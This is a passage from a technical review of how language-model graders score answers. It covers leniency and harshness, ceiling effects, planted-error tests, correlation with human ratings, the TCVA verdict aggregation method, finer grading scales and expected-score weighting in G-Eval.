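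The samples are also small. If all 30 of a system's answers are perfect, its true share of imperfect answers could still be as high as 10%.

For faithfulness, the two people and the grader checked the same statements from each answer. The grader agreed with the people on 93% of the 175 statements in the social media answers. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.01, compared with 0.62 between the two people. The agreement between the two people implies that they approved about 94% of the statements, so a grader that approved everything would have agreed with them about as often.

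### Lenient and harsh graders

If people find faults in answers that a grader scores as perfect, the grader is too lenient. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) reported early evidence of such leniency. In the study, eleven language models marked answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect, using a list of reference answers.

Thakur and colleagues assume that a grader gives the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise passes the answer with probability P₊. A P₊ above 0.5 indicates leniency. They estimated P₊ at 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for Llama 3 70B and 0.99 for Llama 2 70B, but at 0.19 for JudgeLM 7B, a model trained for grading.

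A lenient grader by this definition doesn't always give higher average scores than people do. If a fraction q of the answers are correct, the grader's pass rate differs from q by

(1 − P_c)(P₊ − q).

GPT-4 Turbo had a P_c of 0.87, so it would raise a true pass rate of 50% by 2.5 percentage points but lower one of 90% by 2.7. At the higher rate, most answers are correct, so the grader has more chances to fail a good answer than to pass a bad one. This may partly explain why the graders that agreed best with people wrongly failed more answers than they wrongly passed.

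GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were not specific enough. In one example, the answer to a question about the names of the five Tudor monarchs gave "Edward", "Mary" and "Elizabeth" without their numbers. Some people would accept that answer, so part of this leniency may be a disagreement about the marking rule.

Those models are now old, and later studies have found harsh graders as well as lenient ones. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven gave lower scores than people did. The models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

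The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and little is known about the people who gave them. A second test used 1,400 English essays that two trained raters had each scored. All 11 models in this test gave lower scores than the raters, by an average of 12% to 31% of the scale. The two raters differed from each other by only about 1%.

A new version of a model can also grade much more harshly or leniently than the last one. On the Portuguese essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 125 points higher than Nova Lite. Upgrading the grader may therefore change the share of top scores even when the answers are the same.

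On the Portuguese set, the models scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this difference would appear even with unbiased graders. An essay with a very high human score probably got it partly because the human was generous, so a second grader will tend to score it lower. To allow for this, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the models' scores with the other rater's. The models' scores were still compressed towards the middle on two of the four essay sets, but not on the third, and the pattern was reversed on the fourth.

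Students wrote all of these essays, and graders may treat text by language models differently. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), an LLM grader rated feedback written by teaching assistants lower than people did, and feedback written by a language model higher. This suggests that the results for student essays don't rule out leniency towards generated answers, which are what most LLM graders score.

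Prompt wording also affects scores, but it may change their level more than their order. When Son and colleagues regraded their mathematics solutions with two other prompts, the level of the scores changed, but the new rankings had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with the original ones. They reported this check only for the two GPT-OSS graders. For the Qwen graders, whose scores were concentrated near 10, a more lenient prompt could turn small differences into ties.

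### Damaging answers by degrees

Adding an error to a copy of an answer produces a pair whose relative quality is known without human scores. The damaged copy should score lower, since even a perfect score has room to fall, but a small error may leave it at the ceiling if the original is much better than the top score requires. Increasing the damage in steps shows how bad an answer has to be before its score drops.

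In an early test of this kind, published by the evaluation software company Arize, Jolley and a co-author misspelled varying shares of the words in a passage and asked models to rate the share of misspelled words from 0 to 10, where 10 meant that every word was misspelled. GPT-4 gave a 10 to every passage with at least 10% of its words misspelled. The test is now of historical interest only, because it used models that are several generations old and measured their ability to estimate a proportion, not to judge quality.

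In *DHP Benchmark*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested graders on more realistic tasks. They took 100 good texts from each of six datasets covering summaries, story endings, answers to questions and translations, then damaged them in several ways, often with a minor and a major version. For news summaries, which averaged 340 characters, one test deleted 10 characters in its minor version and 50 in its major version. Another pair of tests shuffled two sentences or all of them.

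Each grader scored the original and damaged texts separately, five times each, and Wang and colleagues averaged the five scores. A one-sided Wilcoxon test then checked whether the originals scored higher. If the grader had scored several qualities, such as fluency and coherence, they combined the p-values. The result is the discernment score,

D = log(p) / log(0.05).

A p-value of 0.05 gives a D of 1, and a p-value of 0.0025 gives a D of 2. Most graders averaged above 1, so they could usually detect the damage, but their worst results were much lower. On summaries of scientific articles, every grader except GPT-4 Turbo scored below 1 for at least one type of damage.

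D can be high even when the grader fails to detect the damage in most texts. Suppose 95 of the 100 damaged texts get the same score as the originals and the other five get lower scores. The usual Wilcoxon test discards the 95 ties, and the p-value for the remaining five pairs is about 0.03, which gives a D of 1.16. Reporting the share of tied pairs alongside D would show how often the grader missed the damage.

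The study also shows that a grader can give good texts high scores and still detect errors. When Wang and colleagues replaced names and other details in news summaries with fictional ones, all five graders lowered their scores. Scores from Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen fell from high to moderate, while those from GPT-4 Turbo and Vicuna started moderate and fell much lower. A histogram of scores for the original summaries alone would have made the first three graders look less useful than they were.

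### Errors that don't change the score

Newer graders still miss many planted errors, including serious ones. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three medical benchmarks that score answers against a checklist of criteria. OpenAI's o3 model answered the questions, and another model added one error to each answer, such as a wrong dose, a missed danger sign or an invented study. Each benchmark's own grader then scored both versions against that benchmark's criteria.

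Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. If each tie counts as half a win, the original's best win rate was 0.599, on HealthBench, compared with 0.5 for random scores. The original therefore won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost on HealthBench. Since ties were more common than wins, at least 40% of the pairs there tied.

Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, physiotherapists and a pharmacist, examined 117 pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80% of these reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly about the importance of wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, but the criteria were especially poor at detecting both.

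The ties seem to have occurred mainly because no criterion covered the fact that had changed. A ceiling is unlikely to explain most of them, because the original answers averaged 0.61 on HealthBench. HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, compared with about 11 for HealthBench, and its criteria could barely separate the original answers from the damaged ones. Ties remained the most common result on HealthBench when Gemini 3.1 Pro or GLM 5.2 replaced the original grader.

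Another experiment supports this explanation. Farrow and colleagues graded 490 pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers with detailed criteria, most of which checked specific facts. For the hardest errors, 3.6% of pairs tied. When they removed the criteria that checked facts, 39% tied.

Farrow and colleagues tried a different method on 380 tied pairs, splitting the answers into claims and searching for evidence about each one. This method flagged the planted error in about 78% of pairs, but it also flagged claims in 55% of o3's original answers. Nobody checked whether those claims were wrong. Some may have been real errors, because the original answers were only assumed to be better than the damaged versions.

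This last problem is a reason to include harmless edits in such tests. Without them, a grader that lowers the score of any altered text would appear to detect every error. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) includes such edits as controls. It plants single errors in records of the steps an AI system took to carry out a medical task, and ranks the errors by potential harm. One type of error multiplies or divides a dose of potassium or magnesium by ten. The system's final answer stays the same in those cases, so a grader that reads only that answer cannot detect the error.

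The information available to the grader can matter more than the type of error. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared ratings of four kinds of planted error, with and without an image to check the text against. For errors about someone's age, GPT-4o's estimated score was 46 with the image and 78 without it, while the estimates for people were 53 and 51. People also scored colour errors 20 points lower than age errors, but GPT-4o's scores for the two did not differ significantly. A lenient score may therefore reflect missing evidence or different priorities, even when the grader has found the error.

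### When a ceiling could explain a result

A ceiling can also create an apparent effect, because if a grader always gives an answer the top score, any prompt change that affects the scores must lower the average. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had to consider this explanation for their results in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*.

One study tested whether a previous score influences a new one, a bias called anchoring. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random from below 4. Average scores were lower in this condition for all eight models, and the drop was statistically significant for seven. The average drop across the models was about 0.25 points.

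The texts were fairly good, and many already scored close to 5, so Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 model-text pairs that averaged between 3.0 and 4.5 in the ordinary condition. Scores fell in 50 of these pairs, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23 points. That is almost as large as the overall change, so closeness to the ceiling can't be the whole explanation.

A ceiling effect may still be part of the explanation. Before adjustment, scores fell by 0.21 points less for each point of distance from the ceiling. After adjusting for the model and the type of task, the estimate was 0.30, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.65. An average of 4.4 can also include many individual scores of 5, so the 60 combinations were not entirely free of ceiling effects.

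In a closer test of one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 without a previous score in the prompt and 4.36 with one. The size of the previous score made little difference. Because that score was random and contained no information about the text, the wider range of grades was not evidence of better grading, though a developer who looked only at the histograms might conclude that adding the score had fixed a ceiling effect.

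### What a correlation with human ratings can prove

Correlation with human scores does not measure a grader's leniency. In the study of Portuguese essays, the 12 graders' Pearson correlations were all between 0.47 and 0.56, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Sunkavalli also tested a correction that adds a constant to all of a grader's scores. This made the scores more accurate, but it can't separate answers that have the same score.

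A high correlation doesn't prove that a metric can compare systems, either. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) examined this problem at the French telecommunications company Orange. Employees wrote 96 questions about the company's documents, and one RAG system answered them. Two evaluators rated the answers from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated at 0.85. Brabant compared the average of their ratings with metrics from four libraries, Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik.

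RAGChecker's claim recall measures the retrieved text and doesn't use the system's answer, but its correlation with the ratings of the answers was close to 0.7. A direct measure of retrieval, the share of the relevant words that the system retrieved, had a correlation of only 0.35. Good retrieval helps a system answer correctly, but Brabant doubts that this could explain claim recall's strong correlation with the ratings. Claim recall may partly measure how easy the question is.

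Brabant illustrates this with an imaginary metric that scores only how easy the question is. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so the metric would correlate with human ratings. But it would give every system the same score on each question, so it could not show which system was better.

If half of the variance in human ratings comes from the easiness of the questions, a perfect measure of easiness would have a high correlation with the ratings, √0.5 or about 0.71. The same problem can arise with two systems if the evaluator pools all their answers.

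| Question | System | Human rating | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 5 | 0.95 |
| Easy | B | 4 | 0.95 |
| Hard | A | 3 | 0.40 |
| Hard | B | 2 | 0.40 |

The correlation across the four answers is 0.89. People prefer system A on both questions, but the metric gives the two systems equal scores each time. None of its scores are 0 or 1, so the share of extreme scores would not reveal the problem.

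To avoid this problem, evaluators need at least two answers to each question, so they can count how often the metric prefers the same answer as people do. With more systems, they can calculate the correlation separately for each question and average the results. Brabant cites research on machine translation showing that this greatly reduces the influence of the source text. Two other studies he cites found that this method also distinguished good metrics from bad ones better than correlating the systems' average scores did.

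Brabant argues that a low correlation is easier to interpret, because it shows that a metric doesn't measure the quality in question. This is reasonable if the human ratings vary enough. It doesn't apply to the anatomy and social media answers that Rehman and colleagues tested, because people gave every answer a 1, so the correlation is undefined for any grader. Coarse or saturated scores can also lower an accurate grader's correlation, as the earlier calculations showed.

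The Orange data also include 15 questions that the documents don't answer, so a metric that gives every evasive reply a 0 would disagree with people about correct replies to these questions. The main results are correlations and don't include the share of scores at 0 or 1. According to Orange's *Evaluation of RAG Metrics in an Application Context*, the company has released the metric and human scores, so others can calculate that share for each metric. The data cover only one system, so they can't show whether any metric would rank two systems correctly.

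## Experiments with finer scales and graded verdicts

A grader limited to yes or no has to give a nearly perfect claim the same grade as a perfect one. Several researchers have tried scales with more levels, for single claims or for whole answers.

### Five verdict levels and a strictness setting

Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation (TCVA) replaces yes-or-no verdicts with five levels and lets the developer choose how heavily bad claims count. Meshkov (2026) argues in *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* that one false statement should remove most of a medical tool's score but may matter little in a casual chatbot.

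An LLM splits the answer into at most eight claims, then gives each claim one of five verdicts, each with a fixed weight.

| Verdict | Weight | Meaning for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 1.0 | The retrieved text supports the whole claim |
| Mostly | 0.9 | The claim rests on the text but changes it slightly |
| Partially | 0.7 | About half of the claim comes from the text |
| Minor | 0.3 | The text shares some words with the claim but doesn't confirm it |
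| None | 0.0 | The claim has no connection to the text |

The method combines the n weights with a power mean:

M = ((w₁^p + w₂^p + … + wₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

When p = 1, this is the ordinary average. A larger p gives more influence to the highest weights, and a smaller p gives more to the lowest. The developer sets p indirectly by choosing a number T between 0.1 (strict) and 1.0 (lenient), with p = −8 + 22.5(T − 0.1). Meshkov calls T the temperature, but it is unrelated to the sampling temperature of a language model.

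The last step penalizes unsupported claims. It multiplies the power mean by (1 − f)^(1.5 − T), where f is the share of None verdicts.

Suppose the museum's system answers that the museum opens at ten, an adult ticket costs 12 euros, last entry is around four, and the ticket desk takes cards. The grader's verdicts are Fully, Fully, Mostly and None, so the weights are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0. At T = 0.5, p is 1 and the average is 2.9/4 = 0.725. A quarter of the verdicts are None, so the penalty multiplies the average by 0.75 and the final score is 0.54.

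At T = 0.9, p is 10. The tenth powers of the weights are 1, 1, 0.349 and 0, which average 0.587, and the tenth root of 0.587 is 0.948. The penalty is now 0.75^0.6 = 0.841, and the final score is 0.80.

| T | p | Power mean | Penalty factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −8 | almost 0 | 0.67 | almost 0 |
| 0.3 | −3.5 | almost 0 | 0.71 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 5.5 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
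| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Ragas's verdict ratio would be 0.75 if the grader accepted the claim about last entry. TCVA's score at T = 0.5 is lower because the None verdict counts twice, once in the average and again in the penalty. If an answer has only Fully and None verdicts, its score at T = 0.5 is the square of Ragas's ratio. Meshkov describes the settings around 0.5 as very close to Ragas, but for such answers T = 0.7 is much closer.

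The choice of T also doesn't affect the order of answers that have only Fully and None verdicts, because their score, like the ratio, always falls as the share of None verdicts rises. T can change a ranking only if the grader uses the three levels in between.

### Answers that still score 1

The power mean of identical numbers is that number, so an answer with only Fully verdicts scores 1 at every value of T. Any other verdict brings the score below 1. TCVA can reduce the share of perfect scores only if the grader gives Mostly or less to claims that would have passed a yes-or-no test.

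In the earlier example, each answer has five independent claims, and each claim has a 90% chance of passing a yes-or-no test, so 59% of answers have a verdict ratio of 1. If the TCVA grader rates 80% of the passing claims Fully and the rest Mostly, the share of perfect scores falls to 19%. If it rates 98% of them Fully, the share falls only to 53%.

Meshkov's final prompt makes the second case more likely. It counts a paraphrase as Fully, although the published definition of Mostly covers claims that restate the text with slight changes. This rule may be sensible for judging faithfulness, but it makes the second-highest level much less useful.

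Lenient settings also raise the scores of imperfect answers towards the top of the scale. At T = 0.9, an answer with one Fully and three Minor verdicts scores 0.87, compared with 0.48 at T = 0.5. Any answer of up to eight claims with at least one Fully verdict and no None verdicts scores 0.81 or more. This crowding wouldn't show up in the extreme-score share, because none of these scores is exactly 1.

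### A floor at strict settings

When T is below about 0.46, p is negative. Zero can't be raised to a negative power, so the method replaces a weight of 0 with one billionth. A single None verdict then dominates the power mean, and the museum answer scores about one billionth at T = 0.3.

If each of an answer's five claims independently has a 10% chance of a None verdict, 41% of answers will have at least one None and score almost 0. An ordinary verdict ratio would give fewer than 0.1% of answers a score of 0. A developer who chose a strict setting to spread out the scores would instead get a large cluster near 0.

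A count of scores exactly equal to 0 would miss this cluster, even though every score in it rounds to 0.00 at two decimals. Spearman correlation would miss it too, because the tiny scores still rank the answers by their share of None verdicts.

One of Meshkov's examples shows how abrupt the change is. An answer lists three correct symptoms of a heart attack but then refers the patient to a therapist, although the source calls for immediate hospitalisation. Meshkov estimates that an expert would give it 0.3 to 0.5. With three Fully verdicts and one None, TCVA gives a score in that range only if T is between about 0.47 and 0.49. At the T values recommended for medicine, 0.1 to 0.3, the score is almost 0.

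### Tests against Ragas and DeepEval

Meshkov compared the three methods using human ratings of news summaries and of responses in conversations. GPT-4.1-mini was the grader in every case. The table shows Spearman correlations with the human ratings, including TCVA's best and worst results among the five values of T that Meshkov tried.

| Method | Faithfulness (172 summaries) | Relevance (196 summaries) | Dialogue (198 responses) |
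|---|---|---|---|
| TCVA, best T | 0.667 | 0.480 | 0.173 |
| TCVA, worst T | 0.642 | 0.452 | 0.153 |
| Ragas | 0.676 | 0.411 | 0.171 |
| DeepEval | 0.395 | 0.315 | −0.052 |

TCVA and Ragas are practically equal on faithfulness and dialogue. TCVA leads on relevance (p = 0.041), but Meshkov picked the best T for each dataset using the same human ratings, and the p-value doesn't account for that choice. TCVA did better than Ragas on relevance at all five settings of T, so it leads whichever one is used, but the lead may not be statistically significant once the choice of T is accounted for.

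The samples also differ from a typical test set. Meshkov sorted the texts into five bands by human score and drew equal numbers from each, so that high scores wouldn't dominate. This is a reasonable way to test agreement across the whole scale, but it removes many of the nearly perfect answers that cause ceiling effects, and a wide spread of quality tends to raise correlations. Meshkov doesn't report how many scores were exactly 0 or 1, so the tests don't show whether TCVA reduces either share.

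Measured against the human ratings, TCVA had a smaller average error than Ragas on relevance (0.211 compared with 0.365) and dialogue (0.501 compared with 0.516), but a larger one on faithfulness (0.356 compared with 0.259). On dialogue, both did worse than a tool that gave every response 0.5, whose average error could not have been above 0.5.

Meshkov then removed one part of the method at a time and recalculated the scores from the same verdicts.

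| Version | Faithfulness | Relevance | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.667 | 0.480 | 0.226 |
| No penalty | 0.610 | 0.485 | 0.221 |
| Ordinary average instead of power mean | 0.663 | 0.480 | 0.218 |
| Two verdict levels | 0.615 | 0.236 | 0.256 |

The full method's dialogue figure is higher here than in the main results, and Meshkov doesn't explain the difference.

The power mean contributed almost nothing. The penalty mattered for faithfulness, where the best T was 0.9. At that setting, bad verdicts barely lower the power mean, so without the penalty an answer with three Fully verdicts and one None would lose less than 3% of its score. The exact weights also mattered little, since using evenly spaced ones (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0) changed the correlations by less than 0.01.

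The five levels made the largest difference on relevance, but reducing them to two also lowered the correlation for faithfulness by 0.052, nearly as much as removing the penalty did. To get two levels, Meshkov counted Fully and Mostly as 1 and everything else as 0, so a Partially verdict fell from 0.7 to 0. The drop to 0.236 on relevance shows how much information that cutoff discards. A grader asked for a yes or no from the start might use a different cutoff and do better.

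The comparison with Ragas doesn't settle this. Ragas's documented answer relevance metric compares questions instead of counting verdicts, and Meshkov doesn't specify which Ragas metric produced the 0.411.

On dialogue, two levels did slightly better than five, by 0.03. Meshkov suggests that the extra levels may add noise when responses are short. But the 95% interval for TCVA's main dialogue result runs from 0.035 to 0.300, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

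### What a third grade adds

*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) adds a mathematical argument against reducing grades to pass or fail. Cole studied graders whose verdicts serve as rewards for training a language model. He assumes that the grader has a hidden score for each criterion and passes the answer if this score is above a cutoff.

Suppose the hidden scores are normally distributed, with an average 0.5 above the cutoff and a standard deviation of 1. Then 69% of answers pass. If every score moves twice as far from the cutoff, the average is 1 above it, the standard deviation is 2, and 69% still pass. The pass rate depends only on the average's distance above the cutoff divided by the standard deviation, so it can't show that the scores have spread out.

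A second cutoff, one unit below the first, creates a middle grade. In the first case, 24% of answers fall between the cutoffs, compared with 15% in the second case. The evaluator now has two equations and can solve for both the average and the standard deviation.

Cole proves the same result for several criteria at once. If the hidden scores follow a joint normal distribution and every criterion is pass or fail, stretching any criterion's scores around its cutoff does not change the probability of any combination of verdicts. With three or more grades and fixed cutoffs, any such stretch changes the probabilities.

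Cole used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to grade solutions to mathematics and science problems on seven criteria, with grades of 0, 0.5 and 1. For each criterion on each of two datasets, Cole multiplied the fitted distances from the cutoff by 1.5. None of the 14 changes was detectable with two grades. With three grades, a statistical test on 1,024 answers detected each change at least 96.5% of the time. The test used the exact distributions before and after the change, which no evaluator would have in practice.

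The result concerns the information in the verdicts and doesn't imply fewer perfect scores. Cole's middle grade lies below the pass mark, so the roughly 17% of ratings that received it would all have been 0 under pass or fail. The ratings of 1 are the same under both systems, so the third grade reduces a floor effect but not a ceiling effect. To reduce a ceiling effect, the extra grade has to divide the answers that currently pass, as TCVA's "Mostly" does.

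Under the normal model, a fourth or fifth grade adds nothing more of this kind. Each extra grade also requires another cutoff that has to stay fixed, and Cole found that the existing cutoffs had drifted during training by more than sampling noise would explain. Some changes can't be detected with any number of grades. Cole constructed two sets of answers whose implied accuracy differed by 18 percentage points but whose grades had identical distributions. None of these tests used human ratings, so they don't show that the middle grade matches people's judgments of quality.

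### Removing the middle verdict

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested how removing the middle of three verdicts affects a comparison of graders. Language models planned which software tools to call, and in what order, to carry out a user's request. Six graders then scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four qualities, such as whether it used the right tools. A program with access to the correct plan computed reference scores between 0 and 1.

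Alignment is 100% minus the average distance between a grader's verdict and the reference. If the reference is 0.33 and the grader gives 0.5, alignment for that verdict is 83%.

For the two-level version, Verma and colleagues changed each verdict of 0.5 to 0 if the reference was below 0.5 and to 1 otherwise. This made every 0.5 count as correct, so a grader that gave 0.5 to everything would have reached 100%.

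The last column below shows roughly what the two-level results would be if each 0.5 counted as half right, which is what a coin flip would score on average.

| Grader | Verdicts of 0.5 | Alignment, three levels | Alignment, two levels | Two levels, 0.5 as half right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 15.2% | 87.6% | 94.7% | 87.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.0% | 87.5% | 95.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 85.4% | 94.7% | 85.4% |
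| GPT-5.4 | 28.2% | 84.8% | 96.6% | 82.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 84.0% | 97.0% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.2% | 81.7% | 90.0% | 83.9% |

The two graders that used 0.5 most often rose to the top, and the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.03. With half credit, the top three graders were the same as on the three-level scale. Most of the change in the rankings therefore comes from how Verma and colleagues filled in the missing verdicts.

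Verma and colleagues conclude that the middle verdict is informative and recommend keeping it. They may be right, but a test that copies the reference can't support that recommendation. Their data on disagreements between graders are more useful. Graders evidently used the middle verdict differently. In the two pairs of graders examined most closely, about 95% or more of the disagreements involved at least one verdict of 0.5. In one pair, Claude gave a 1 where GPT-OSS-20B gave a 0.5 in 18% of all verdicts.

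A middle level also helps little if the prompt discourages its use. The graders' instructions were to give 1 unless there was a clear violation. For hard requests graded without the correct plan, Verma and colleagues also tried a default of 0.5. The change helped most where many of the plans were bad. Average alignment rose from 70.6% to 76.2% on plans from the weakest model, but only from 84.3% to 84.7% on plans from the strongest.

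### Partial credit for each criterion

*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for systems that write research reports, provides evidence against adding a middle level to two-level verdicts. It compares human and LLM verdicts on detailed criteria using macro F1, a measure of agreement that weights each category equally. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with two categories and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. The paper attributes the drop to the ambiguity of partial credit.

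Some of the drop would occur anyway, because random guessing among equally common categories gives a macro F1 of about 0.5 with two categories and 0.33 with three. Macro F1 also counts half credit and no credit as equally wrong when a person gave full credit. The three-level verdicts may still have been worse, but comparing the total scores with human rankings of the reports would be a fairer test.

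*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether finer verdicts are useful in practice by training models on them. The grader either marked each criterion true or false or scored it from 0 to 10. The model being trained wrote eight answers to each question and learned from the differences between their total scores, so it learned nothing from a question when all eight answers tied.

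The 0-to-10 scores reduced ties in all eight training settings, and in seven of them they also reduced the share of questions on which all eight answers tied. With GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, the trained models also did better in seven of eight comparisons. The gains were small, between 0.005 and 0.032 on a scale with a maximum of 1. With a much weaker grader, finer scores helped in only three of eight comparisons.

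Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-OSS-20B's judgments against the majority verdict of three stronger models in four settings, and in all four the judgments were slightly less accurate on the finer scale. The less accurate verdicts still trained better models, possibly because a partly wrong difference between two answers' scores is more useful for training than a tie. A developer who needs a correct verdict on each criterion would have less reason to switch to the finer scale.

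### Scales from 0 to 5, 10 and 100

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* that language models' holistic scores agreed best with people's on a scale from 0 to 5. Twelve graduate students and six language models rated 150 items on three scales. The items came from six benchmarks on subjects such as sentence similarity, toxicity and summary quality.

The table shows intraclass correlations. Unlike Pearson correlation, this coefficient also falls when one set of scores is consistently higher than the other.

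| Scale | People and models | Among people | Among models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 74 out of 100. They did this to separate the effect of the numerical range from the effect of the number of levels. Their result therefore isn't evidence that fewer levels are better.

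The poor result for the 0 to 10 scale may also have more to do with the people than the models. The models agreed with one another slightly better on that scale than on the other two, while the people agreed less. Most of the drop came from the six men, whose agreement fell from 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale to 0.836 on the 0 to 10 scale. Agreement among the six women stayed at 0.93. A different panel might not show the same drop.

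The best scale also varied by task. The 0–5 scale gave the highest agreement on four of the six benchmarks, the 0–100 scale on sentence similarity, and the 0–10 scale on answers to open-ended questions. These differences are uncertain because each benchmark had only 25 items.

A larger study with newer models found smaller errors on finer scales. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the sentiment or toxicity of about 500 sentences each on four scales. The two coarse scales used whole numbers, from 1 to 7 and from −3 to 3. The two fine scales had about a hundred levels, from 0 to 100 and from 0 to 1 with two decimals. After conversion to the scale from 1 to 7, the average error was 0.44 points on the fine scales and 0.55 on the coarse ones.

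Rounding probably explains about half of this gap. The reference scores were averages over 10 or 15 people, so many of them were fractions that a whole number can't match. If a grader's errors are roughly normal and average 0.44 points, rounding its scores to whole numbers raises the average error to about 0.50. On the scale from −3 to 3, models also rated sentences as more toxic than people did, by 0.31 points on average, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral" instead of moderately toxic.

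An older result suggests that graders may not be able to use every level of a long scale. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a test on ELITR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, in which GPT-4's scores from 1 to 10 were compared with human scores. The ten levels formed only three distinct groups, 1 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 10. Newer graders may make finer distinctions, but the result shows how a long scale can hide saturation. If a grader spreads its scores evenly from 6 to 10, the histogram shows no obvious ceiling effect, even though the differences between those scores mean nothing.

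*Conversation-as-Data RAG* uses a scale of 0, 1 and 2. If a score of 2 replaced GPT-4's scores from 6 to 10, many more answers would get the maximum score, but almost no information about quality would be lost.

### Information or noise

Whether an extra level helps depends on where it falls on the scale and whether the grader can place answers in it correctly. In the earlier example, a pass-or-fail grader passes the best 90% of answers, and its scores have a correlation of 0.59 with normally distributed quality. The table shows the effect of adding a third level that splits either the passing or the failing answers into two equal groups.

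| Scoring | Tie rate | Pearson correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 82% | 0.59 |
| Failing answers split by quality (0, 0.5, 1) | 82% | 0.58 |
| Passing answers split by quality (0, 0.5, 1) | 42% | 0.87 |
| Passing answers split at random (0, 0.5, 1) | 42% | 0.40 |
| Passing answers split by quality (0, 0.9, 1) | 42% | 0.68 |
| Passing answers split at random (0, 0.9, 1) | 42% | 0.58 |

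Adding a score level changes almost nothing if it only divides the few failing answers. Dividing the large group at the top can be very valuable, but if the grader can't tell those passing answers apart, the new level makes the scores worse. The tie rate falls by the same amount either way, so fewer ties are not evidence of a better grader.

The last two rows use TCVA's weights for None, Mostly and Fully. Because Mostly's weight of 0.9 is close to Fully's weight of 1, the extra level helps less when it reflects real differences and does little harm when it doesn't. A developer who hasn't yet checked the grader's finer distinctions could reasonably start with weights like these.

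A grader can be consistently wrong, for example by always giving longer answers a higher score, so grading the same answers repeatedly is only a partial check on its accuracy. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, scores from 0 to 10 were more repeatable than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings, including some where the scores were less accurate.

A more direct check is to have people compare answers that all pass a yes-or-no test and see whether they prefer the ones that score higher on the finer scale. Meshkov has released the code and experiment results, and the human ratings are also public, so anyone could test whether summaries with only "Fully" verdicts received higher human ratings than those with a mix of "Fully" and "Mostly".

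## Experiments that use the grader's probabilities

An evaluator can also get finer scores without changing the scale by using the expected score, which is the average of all the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Ordinary grading usually keeps only the most probable score. The probabilities come from the model's predictions of the next token. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a short number is often a single token.

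Suppose a grader rates two of the museum's answers on a scale from 1 to 5. It assigns a 5 a probability of 0.9 for the first answer and 0.6 for the second, and assigns the remaining probability to a 4. Both answers get a 5, the most probable score, but their expected scores are 4.9 and 4.6.

Ranking answers by expected score can also reverse their order. If one answer has a 55% chance of a 5 and a 45% chance of a 2, and another is certain to get a 4, ordinary grading ranks the first answer higher because its most likely score is 5. Its expected score is 3.65, so ranking by expected score puts it second.

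### G-Eval

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) made early use of this weighting in *G-Eval*. They had noticed that one digit, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, often dominated a grader's scores. Models also wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties.

They tested the weighting on SummEval, a set of news summaries that people had rated for four qualities. The table shows average correlations with the human ratings.

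| Grader | Spearman, single score | Spearman, expected score | Kendall, single score | Kendall, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.346 | 0.401 | 0.317 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4 | 0.502 | 0.514 | 0.446 | 0.418 |

With GPT-4, the weighting lowered the Kendall coefficient and raised the other. Liu, Iter and colleagues attribute the higher Kendall coefficient for single scores to ties and don't consider the comparison fair.

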